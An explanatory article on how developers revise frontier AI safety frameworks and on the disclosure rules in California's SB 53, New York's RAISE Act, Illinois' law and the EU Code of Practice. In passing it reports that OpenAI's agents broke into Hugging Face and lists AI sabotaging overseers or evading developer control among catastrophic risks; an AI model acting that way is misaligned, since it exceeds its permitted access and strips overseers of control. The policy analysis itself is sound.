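# How developers must disclose material changes to their frontier AI safety frameworks

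## What a safety framework is and how it gets revised

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it assesses, limits and governs catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Such risks include a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model's help and an AI system sabotaging the people who oversee it. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Developers often revise these documents, adding or dropping promises. Since 1 January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to publish a materially changed framework with a justification for the change.

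### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks centre on a promise that the developer will have certain protections in place if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. That ability is called the capability threshold, and the developer uses evaluations to test whether a model has reached it. The protections, or safeguards, include filters on users' requests and the model's answers, monitoring for misuse, and limits on who gets access. Security measures guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who obtains them can run the model without the developer's filters. Governance provisions set out who in the company decides, who checks the decision, and where an employee can report a breach.

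Some safeguards apply long before the public sees a model. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes (sealed computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the logic of these frameworks in terms familiar to risk managers in older industries. A key risk indicator measures the danger, a key control indicator measures the protection, and when the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must have reached its own. A developer that cannot get its controls to that level should pause development or deployment. The paper also recommends that each developer state a risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of harm it will accept. It scored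 twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from this risk management tradition. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Several developers have since replaced the frameworks that were scored, and the criteria are demanding, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to work out their practices. One reason for the low scores is that much of the frameworks' language is discretionary ("may consider", "as appropriate"), which also makes it hard to tell when a developer has changed a commitment.

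Revisions to a safety framework change the commitments in it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, defines a commitment as any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" down to "may". A plain present-tense sentence, such as "we test every model before release", counts as a strong commitment because the present tense in a policy document describes a standing practice.

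### One commitment taken apart

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains an if-then commitment on chemical and biological weapons. If an AI system can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections (ASL, or AI Safety Level, is Anthropic's scale of safeguards). These include automated filters at least as robust as the ones Anthropic first built for this purpose, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters, continual attempts to break the protections, with bounties for outsiders who find flaws, and security controls.

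Anthropic may change the specifics of this promise as long as the measures stay equally robust or get stronger, and it will describe updates in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It also recommends that all developers in the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

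The entry does not include a test for whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify in detail in advance which evaluations will show this, so it judges case by case and gives its reasoning in the Risk Reports.

An edit almost anywhere in the entry could change the promise. Deleting "at least as robust" would remove the benchmark for the filters, and changing "will maintain" to "expect to maintain" would turn a duty into a forecast. Either edit would change only a few words in a 21-page document.

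### From company policy to law

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. At the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in May 2024, leading companies pledged to publish such frameworks, and twelve had done so by the time Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks.

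Anthropic began its framework as a voluntary policy, but lawmakers have since built on such documents, and regulators now consult them to learn what developers have promised. In the European Union, a provider of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, whose signatories supply their frameworks to the EU AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines if they violate it. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws that apply later.

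Any list of current versions goes out of date quickly, since Anthropic alone issued five between February and July 2026. Its version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. For the other main developers, the latest texts that Zhu had collected by September 2026 were version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 2 of Meta's framework, a 2026 edition of Microsoft's and a June 2026 edition of xAI's. The OpenAI entry is the most likely to be out of date, because Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was working on a new Preparedness Framework.

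### Why developers revise

Events forced OpenAI to rewrite its framework. Its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a forthcoming model, Astra, had come near the framework's critical threshold for cyberattack capability. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

A developer can also conclude from new evidence that it overestimated a risk. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards if a model could replicate itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic made that ability a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing instead, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level first described, did not call for ASL-3 protections. The same revision added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development, and a March 2025 revision added one for models that could substantially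 help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

Developers sometimes revise a framework because a commitment proves impractical. Anthropic's 2023 policy included two figures for testing: 1% of computing power for elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability) and a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It replaced both figures with more general requirements. In 2025 it also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

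Competition prompted the largest change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still allowed the company to deploy a model past a threshold only with the safeguards that threshold required. Version 3.0, of February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It now promises to delay development or deployment in narrower circumstances: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, or when it has strong evidence that all competitors who will soon match it can show they have contained catastrophic risk and its own protections fall short of theirs. It says it would also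 strongly consider pausing in other cases.

This is a prediction about incentives, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Nathan Calvin, whose list of grievances against the company appears in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the same revision as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's text supports that description. The dispute is over whether the old commitments would have made anyone safer.

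### Learning or loosening

Readers can seldom tell from the wording of an edit which of these reasons prompted it. Anthropic's first policy required a round of evaluations every three months. During the policy's first year, the company finished a round three days late, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. It said that the extra days had let its teams refine their elicitation, and that the three-month interval had pushed them to test more often but less thoroughly. That is a reasonable justification, since a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability. The new rule also required a fresh assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (raw computing power adjusted for better algorithms), regardless of how little time had passed.

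A sceptic could say of the same record that the developer missed a deadline and then doubled the time allowed, so a model could accumulate twice as many months of improvements after its main training before the developer had to retest it. Both descriptions are accurate. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the evaluations got better after October 2024, and a reader can't learn that by comparing the two texts.

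An edit from July 2026 is even harder to judge. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if, among other possibilities, the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In version 3.4, Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that the threshold exists to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady rate is not a strong sign of that. But the edit also rules out a reading of the old text under which the threshold's consequences would have applied sooner. Those consequences include a mandatory external review of any significantly redacted Risk Report on models that meet the threshold.

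Later events favour the innocent explanation somewhat. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. If the July edit was meant to keep Anthropic below the threshold, it did not work for long. Against that, the evaluation organisation METR, which had access to confidential data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, within days of the revision. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models at that date was low.

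### Changelogs and redlines

Outsiders need a record of what changed to tell whether a developer has adapted its framework or weakened it. Stelling and colleagues found this hard to do without stated reasons and changelogs, which are dated lists of revisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company then publishes the new version on or before its effective date and records the differences in a changelog at the end of the document.

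The detail in such a list can vary widely, even within one document. Anthropic's changelog lists five numbered changes for July 2026 and gives reasons for most of them. For example, Anthropic says it will share fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff who hold regular clearance, because the company has grown and some of the material is sensitive. The changelog describes the complete rewrite of February 2026 in two sentences, the second of which refers readers to a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026).

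A redline is a marked-up text that shows every insertion and deletion between two versions but doesn't explain them. Zhu found redlines only from Anthropic, which has published one for each revision since version 2.2 except the rewrite. The revision account is whatever the developer itself publishes to say what changed and why. It includes changelogs, redlines and announcements, as well as a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on changes to the policy since the previous report.

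### Two documents instead of one

Some developers now keep a second framework to meet legal requirements, separate from their older, voluntary policy. The first version of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework dates from December 2025, just before the California statute took effect. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic explains the split in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wants to limit the policy to its central measures against the risks it ranks highest, and to handle legal requirements that exceed or differ from those measures separately. For example, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, whereas SB 53 defines the term with specific thresholds. A single text would have to serve both purposes and might need rewriting whenever a legislature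 changed the law.

A less charitable view is that when the law attaches penalties to a document, a developer has a reason to promise less in it and keep its more ambitious commitments in the voluntary one. In the list that thezvi reproduces, Calvin calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company before or without release. Stelling and colleagues read the California statute as covering internal deployment. The two claims can both be true, because a developer can describe how it manages a risk without committing to anything specific. It therefore matters which document contains a promise, and this can change. Zhu found that Anthropic's commitments on security audits moved from the Responsible Scaling Policy to the compliance framework when the policy was rewritten in February 2026.

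## What the laws require when a framework changes

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its "frontier AI framework" to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two documents on catastrophic risk, and the rule applies to whatever counts as the framework. New York and Illinois have copied California's rule almost word for word. A developer that signs the European Union's Code of Practice records every update in a changelog and gives the new text to a regulator, but the public may see only a summary.

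### Whom California's law covers

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning and other later training. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. These definitions and the other provisions of the statute described here appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the enacted text. The official version is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

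Only large frontier developers need a framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but they are exempt from the 30-day rule. Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a fast-growing company can become subject to the rule on 1 January without having trained anything new.

The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious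 crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition of a framework does not depend on the document's title, so it is not entirely clear whether the 30-day rule covers both documents when a developer publishes one to satisfy SB 53 and also has a voluntary policy. The developer can fairly argue that the rule covers only the first, since the statute refers to "a" framework. But the voluntary policy may also contain protocols for managing the same risks, and the statute does not address that case.

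### Why a revision has legal effect

A large frontier developer must write a framework, implement it, comply with it and publish it on its website. SB 53 does not prescribe particular tests or set an acceptable level of risk. It requires the developer to describe its approach to ten topics:

- national and international standards and industry best practices
- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
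- mitigations
- the review of assessments and mitigations before the developer releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- the use of outside assessors
- updates to the framework
- the security of unreleased model weights
- responses to safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the developer's own use of its models, including a model that circumvents oversight

The developer decides what to promise on each topic and is then legally required to keep those promises. A developer that weakens a promise therefore reduces its own legal obligation.

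Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework without any agency's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new text and explain the change. For example, a framework might promise a round of evaluations every three months, as Anthropic's voluntary policy did until October 2024. A developer that waited five months would violate its framework and therefore the law. The same wait would be lawful if the developer had first changed the interval to six months, as Anthropic did.

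The requirement on updates comes closest to regulating revisions in advance. The developer must describe how it revisits and updates the framework, "including any criteria that trigger updates". It must also describe how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, which SB 53 requires developers to publish with each new or substantially modified model.

The word "any" makes the requirement to disclose update triggers fairly weak. A developer must disclose the criteria it has, such as a serious incident or a new kind of dangerous capability, but one that updates its framework whenever its executives see fit can probably satisfy the clause by describing that practice. Developers also have some reason to keep their criteria loose, because they must comply with what they write. A developer that commits to an update after every serious incident violates its own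 framework if it fails to make one.

### The yearly review and the 30-day rule

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year but has to update it only "as appropriate". If the developer leaves the framework unchanged, it does not have to announce the result of the review, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the review took place.

Under the statute, a large frontier developer that makes "a material modification" to its framework must "clearly and conspicuously publish" the modified framework within 30 days, along with a justification for the modification. This applies whatever prompted the change.

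SB 53 does not require the developer to list its changes, publish a redline or keep the old version online. It sets no standard for what counts as a good justification, and it does not specify which event starts the 30 days. The developer also does not have to notify the state of a revised framework, so officials have to check the developer's website. California's Office of Emergency Services does receive reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of their discovery, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use of models.

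The rule applies only to material changes. But a developer probably can't leave an outdated version online for long, since it must publish the framework it actually applies.

A justification also has to be honest. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule almost certainly covers a developer's explanation of why it dropped a safeguard.

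### What a developer may redact

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under these provisions, including the framework and the justification for changing it, when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

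Revisions to security measures are the most likely to test this rule. A developer might, for example, replace one method of guarding its model weights with a cheaper and weaker one. It could redact the details of the new method and explain that they would help a thief. The public would learn that the security controls had changed but might not learn that they had become weaker. A critic could object that the developer can protect the technical details without hiding that the new control is weaker. The developer could answer that disclosing the weakness would invite an attack. The statute requires the redaction to be "necessary", and a court could accept either argument depending on the facts.

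### Where the 30-day rule came from

SB 53 began in January 2025 without its transparency provisions. Senator Scott Wiener amended the bill in July to add the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a month after a working group convened by the governor issued its final report on frontier AI. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency may have encouraged him to go ahead. The 30-day rule is part of that act, so it entered SB 53 in July at the earliest.

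Lawmakers kept amending the bill. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments had gone into print only late the week before, and some advocates may not have had time to update their positions. The trade group TechNet was among those opposing the bill unless lawmakers amended it. By then the bill contained the definition of catastrophic risk that later became law. The legislature passed it in September 2025, by 29 votes to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025).

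Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That alone does not show that SB 1047 had an equivalent of the 30-day rule. New York's drafts show more clearly how a legislature narrowed such a duty.

### New York's two versions

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amendments as a substantial overhaul that brought the law close to California's.

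The December version used the term "safety and security protocol" for what is now the framework. As AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces it, a large developer had to review its protocol every year to account for changes in its models' capabilities and in industry best practice. If it made material modifications, it had to do the following:

- publish the protocol conspicuously, with appropriate redactions
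- send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's homeland security and emergency services division
- give those officials, on request, a version with redactions only where federal law required them

The developer also had to keep an unredacted copy, with the records and dates of any revisions, for five years beyond the model's deployment. It had no deadline for publishing the revised protocol and did not have to justify the revision.

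An earlier version of the bill, New York Senate Bill 6953-A, would have required developers to republish their protocols after "any modifications". It would also have required protocols detailed enough for an outsider to readily check whether the developer had followed them, and an annual independent audit of the developer's compliance. Before the bill passed, lawmakers removed the audit and the detail requirement and inserted the word "material". As a result, developers don't have to republish a protocol to correct a typing error, but they also initially decide which changes are material.

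The amendment then repealed and replaced the whole article. In the print from the New York State Assembly (2026), a large frontier developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the modified framework and a justification within thirty days, as in California. The yearly review and the grounds for redaction also match California's. The legislative findings follow California's too, including the opening claim that the state leads the world in AI innovation.

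The public gained from this, since the December version did not require the deadline or the justification. State officials, however, no longer receive each revised text automatically, and they lost the express right to demand a nearly unredacted one. Developers no longer have to keep dated records of their revisions, although they must still keep any redacted material for five years.

The amendments also removed the December version's ban on deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could not have avoided that ban by rewriting its protocol. Without it, the Act relies much more on what developers promise in their own frameworks, so revisions to those frameworks matter more.

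The amended Act also covers different companies. The December version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, while the amended version uses California's revenue test. The December version could have covered a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, but the amended version would not.

New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, whereas California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A revision that replaced precise commitments with general aims might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's. New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services power to make rules, and the Act expressly allows that office to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.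 Such a requirement would restore part of what officials lost in the amendment.

The amended duty starts on 1 January 2027, according to the codified text at Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. The December version was due to take effect 90 days after it became law. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* lists that version as effective on 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment, so the older revision duty may formally have been in force for about a week.

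### Illinois and its two start dates

Illinois became the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same size tests, ten topics and grounds for redaction as California's law. Its 30-day rule differs only in specifying that the developer must publish both the modified framework and the justification on its website. California's law expressly requires website publication only for the framework.

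The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From that date, a large frontier developer must keep a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency, listing its names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Whistleblower protections also start then. The duties to write, publish and comply with a framework and to hire an independent auditor begin on 1 January 2028.

The 30-day rule has no start date of its own. It appears in the same section as the framework duty, but the phrase "Beginning January 1, 2028" introduces only the subsection that requires a framework. Read literally, the Act could require a developer that already has a framework to justify its material modifications starting in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the start of the framework obligations in 2028. That reading is more natural, since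 it would be strange to regulate changes to a framework before requiring one. The difference matters little in practice because California's rule already binds developers of this size that fall under its law, and New York's will apply from January 1, 2027.

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws together as a de facto national standard, which is a reasonable description of their rules on revisions. A developer that posts its modified framework and a justification prominently on its website within 30 days will satisfy the revision rule in all three states, unless New York's new office adds requirements.

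### The European changelog

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The provisions on frameworks are in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A provider that does not sign the Code must show another way that it meets the Act's obligations.

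A signatory to the Code must reassess its framework every 12 months, counting from the day it places a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its adherence to the framework, has been or will be materially undermined. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses, changes in how the signatory develops its models, and safeguards that have become materially less effective. The assessment must cover whether the framework is still adequate and whether the signatory has followed it. The state laws require only a yearly review and do not specify what it should examine.

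Whenever a signatory updates its framework, it must include a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, with a version number and a date. This applies to every update, so the signatory does not have to decide whether a change is material. The European changelog must also contain more than the state laws require. In California, a developer can explain why it revised its framework without identifying each edit.

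The signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to the updated framework within five business days of confirming the update.

The public is entitled to see much less than the regulator. A signatory has to publish a summarised version of its framework and updates only if, and insofar as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. It can remove anything that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. If all its models qualify as similarly safe as, or safer than, a model that has already been through the full process, it need not publish the summary of its framework at all. A signatory can therefore give the changelog to the regulator without publishing it.

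In July 2026, Anthropic edited its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If a signatory made the same edit to its framework under the Code, the AI Office would receive the new text and the reasons for the change within about a week, but the public might never see either. Under SB 53, a developer would have to publish both within 30 days if the edit was material, but California's officials would receive nothing directly.

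### The four duties compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Material modification | Material modification | Material modification | Any update |
| **Time limit** | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days after the signatory confirms the update |
| **Recipient** | The public | The public; the state office may add itself by rule | The public, through the developer's website | The AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |
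| **Required content** | Modified framework and a justification | Modified framework and a justification | Modified framework and a justification | Updated framework with a changelog giving how and why it changed, a version number and a date |
| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 on the likelier reading; the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for these models began to apply |

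None of the three state laws defines "material" or "material modification". California's law defines 12 terms and New York's defines 16, but not the one that triggers the revision duty. The laws also use "material" elsewhere. In California's, it describes the risks that count as catastrophic, the false statements a developer must not make and the later training that counts towards a model's computing total. None of these uses settles how important a change to a framework must be to count as material. The term could cover anything from every change in what the developer has promised to only those changes that affect risk.

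By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list does not include "material modification", although the legislature could still define that term later. New York's new office could issue an official definition sooner, because it may adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the Act.

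## Why publishing the changes is thought to matter, and the objections

SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its safety framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification. Supporters of this rule expect public scrutiny to hold developers to their promises. Their argument has five premises:

1. The law makes developers follow rules that they write themselves.
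2. A developer that can change those rules unnoticed can always be in compliance.
3. Outsiders such as regulators, auditors, employees, customers and journalists judge a developer's conduct against the published text.
4. If a developer announces a change and gives its reasons, outsiders can tell whether it has learned something or loosened its standards.
5. A developer that expects to give reasons in public is less likely to loosen its standards without a good one.

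Under the statute, developers write their own rules, and past revisions show that a developer can change a commitment with little or no notice. The evidence for the rest of the argument is weaker. Stated reasons help outsiders judge a change but often don't settle whether it was justified, and it is still a conjecture that having to explain changes restrains AI developers.

### Trust but verify

The thinking behind the law comes from the working group that Governor Newsom convened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls the group's approach "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the state relies on their expertise while outsiders check their claims. The group did not endorse any particular bill, but in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*,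 SB 53's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, presented his transparency amendments as building on the group's approach.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains why a legislature might prefer mandated transparency to detailed rules. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

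Legislatures can learn from revisions to safety frameworks which commitments are practical. If several developers drop the same commitment because it proved impractical, a legislature has a reason not to require it of everyone. It can learn this only if the developers say what they dropped and why.

The California and Carnegie reports share contributors, so they are not independent endorsements. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the first and helped write the second before joining Anthropic, a company that the law regulates. This overlap doesn't make the reports' argument wrong.

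Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law offers no systematic way to check whether developers keep their commitments, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and co-authors, by contrast, write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. The critics have more support in the statute, which doesn't require anyone to audit whether a developer follows its framework. Brundage (2026) also writes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

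According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed one bill that creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems and another that creates a state registry of auditors.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

ARI's larger complaint is that SB 53 sets no minimum standard. A company could announce, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" because it considers them unimportant. A company could also drop a serious commitment by publishing an updated policy. ARI doesn't mention that the company would have to justify the change, but the law sets no standard for the justification either.

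The group contrasted SB 53 with New York's original RAISE Act, which banned unreasonably risky releases. New York has since removed that ban, so none of the three state laws now has the kind of minimum the group wanted. ARI (2026) has proposed that the federal government hold every covered developer's published framework to minimum standards and arrange independent assurance that developers meet them.

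Supporters of disclosure can reply that nobody yet knows what many of those standards should be. The two positions are more compatible than they look. ARI wants standard-setters to draw on the best practices that emerge from companies' commitments, and an agency can compare those practices only if companies publish them. The disclosure duty would also still be useful under a minimum standard, because most frameworks would presumably promise more than the minimum, and developers could still withdraw those additional commitments.

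A related objection is that the duty gives developers a reason to write vague commitments. Suppose one developer promises to test its models every three months and another promises to test them "as appropriate". If both later decide to test once a year, only the first has to revise its framework and publish a justification, because the second's wording already allows the change.

Some indirect evidence suggests that developers think this way. Stelling and colleagues compared five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) with seven others and found that, on 16 of their 65 criteria, one of the seven had the best score. They suggest this may be because companies outside the frontier are under less pressure to keep their promises, and so can more easily publish ambitious ones. If so, stronger legal force could make promises more cautious. But the pattern has other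 possible explanations, and the researchers didn't test which is correct.

The disclosure duty is better at protecting commitments that developers have already published than at encouraging new ones. Replacing "every three months" with "as appropriate" would probably be a material modification, so a developer that has made a precise promise has to explain itself before making it vague, whereas a developer that starts out vague never has to give that explanation.

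### Changing a rule before breaking it

In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to having outside specialists test its safeguards by trying to break them. Stelling and colleagues found that this commitment was gone by August. The new text said only that xAI "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. According to Zhu, xAI published no account of the revision. Skipping external testing that autumn would have violated the February framework but not the August one. Neither version had legal effect in California because SB 53 was not yet in force, but the example shows how a developer can stay in compliance by changing its own framework.

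A developer can also replace a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label. Two contained material changes. Someone who downloaded the framework before the replacement and someone who downloaded it afterwards would have different documents with the same name.

The claim that such a developer can "always" be in compliance is overstated. A revision does not erase a past violation, so the developer has to anticipate the problem and change the text first. The new text will also be on the developer's website, so anyone who kept the old version can compare the two. But developers usually know well in advance when they plan to train or release a model, and few readers keep old versions.

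Critics can accept all this and still object that a notice published after a change does not stop the change. A developer could remove a safeguard, release a model the same day and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. By then, people may already have misused the model.

Requiring advance approval would prevent this, but it would also delay improvements. A developer that discovers a hole in its filters should be able to strengthen its rules immediately. A legislature could require advance approval only for changes that weaken a commitment, but someone would have to decide which changes those are, and some, such as Anthropic's move to six-month testing, are open to dispute.

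Late notice still gives people a chance to respond. Customers can choose another supplier, employees can object, and legislators can turn an abandoned promise into a legal requirement. The best test so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. Publishing the change let critics attack the decision publicly, but the company has not restored the promise.

### Who uses the published text

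Many groups can use a framework. Stelling and colleagues mention regulators checking legal requirements, investors estimating their exposure to risk, companies that build products on a developer's models and may inherit its liabilities, and civil society organisations campaigning for stronger rules. Employees also need to know what a framework currently says, for example to use the anonymous process for reporting possible violations that Anthropic's framework promises its staff.

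Auditors depend on the text most directly, because a compliance audit compares what a developer does with what it has promised. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the current version accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. A developer could then pass the audit because it had deleted the commitment it was failing to meet.

However, the published text may not describe what happens inside the company. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse. They conclude that current frameworks may work better for helping companies develop their own risk management than for letting outsiders hold them accountable. This is a serious problem for the argument, because the public would learn little from even a perfect record of edits if the company's practice no longer matched the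 text.

SB 53 makes some of that drift a violation, because a large developer must comply with its framework, but someone still has to discover it. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The auditors will assess substantial compliance and internal controls, and developers will have to publish a summary and a redacted report, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Audits are the main answer to the objection. They also make notice of changes more useful, because a framework's wording has more practical effect when auditors check compliance with it.

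Another doubt is whether anyone reads these documents, since most customers will never open a 21-page safety policy, let alone compare it with last year's. Supporters' case for publication doesn't depend on most customers reading the policies, because a few specialists can do so on everyone's behalf. Bommasani and colleagues argue for disclosure to the public as well as to officials, partly because governments have limited resources and citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify harms from a technology. Zhu describes one specialist group, the Midas Project, a nonprofit whose AI Policy Watchtower logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

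Comparing versions systematically takes a lot of effort. Zhu had to code 710 entries from twelve revisions, with a language model doing much of the first pass, and then re-examine 249 of them on which the coders disagreed. A volunteer or a reporter with a deadline won't do that for every revision. An informative account from the developer would make the job much easier, which is a practical argument for the duty even if the general public never reads it.

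### Telling learning from loosening

A reader can see that a text has changed without understanding what the change means. Ananny and Crawford argued in their 2018 article *Seeing without Knowing* that the ideal of transparency rests on confusing seeing with knowing, and Zhu applies their criticism to safety frameworks.

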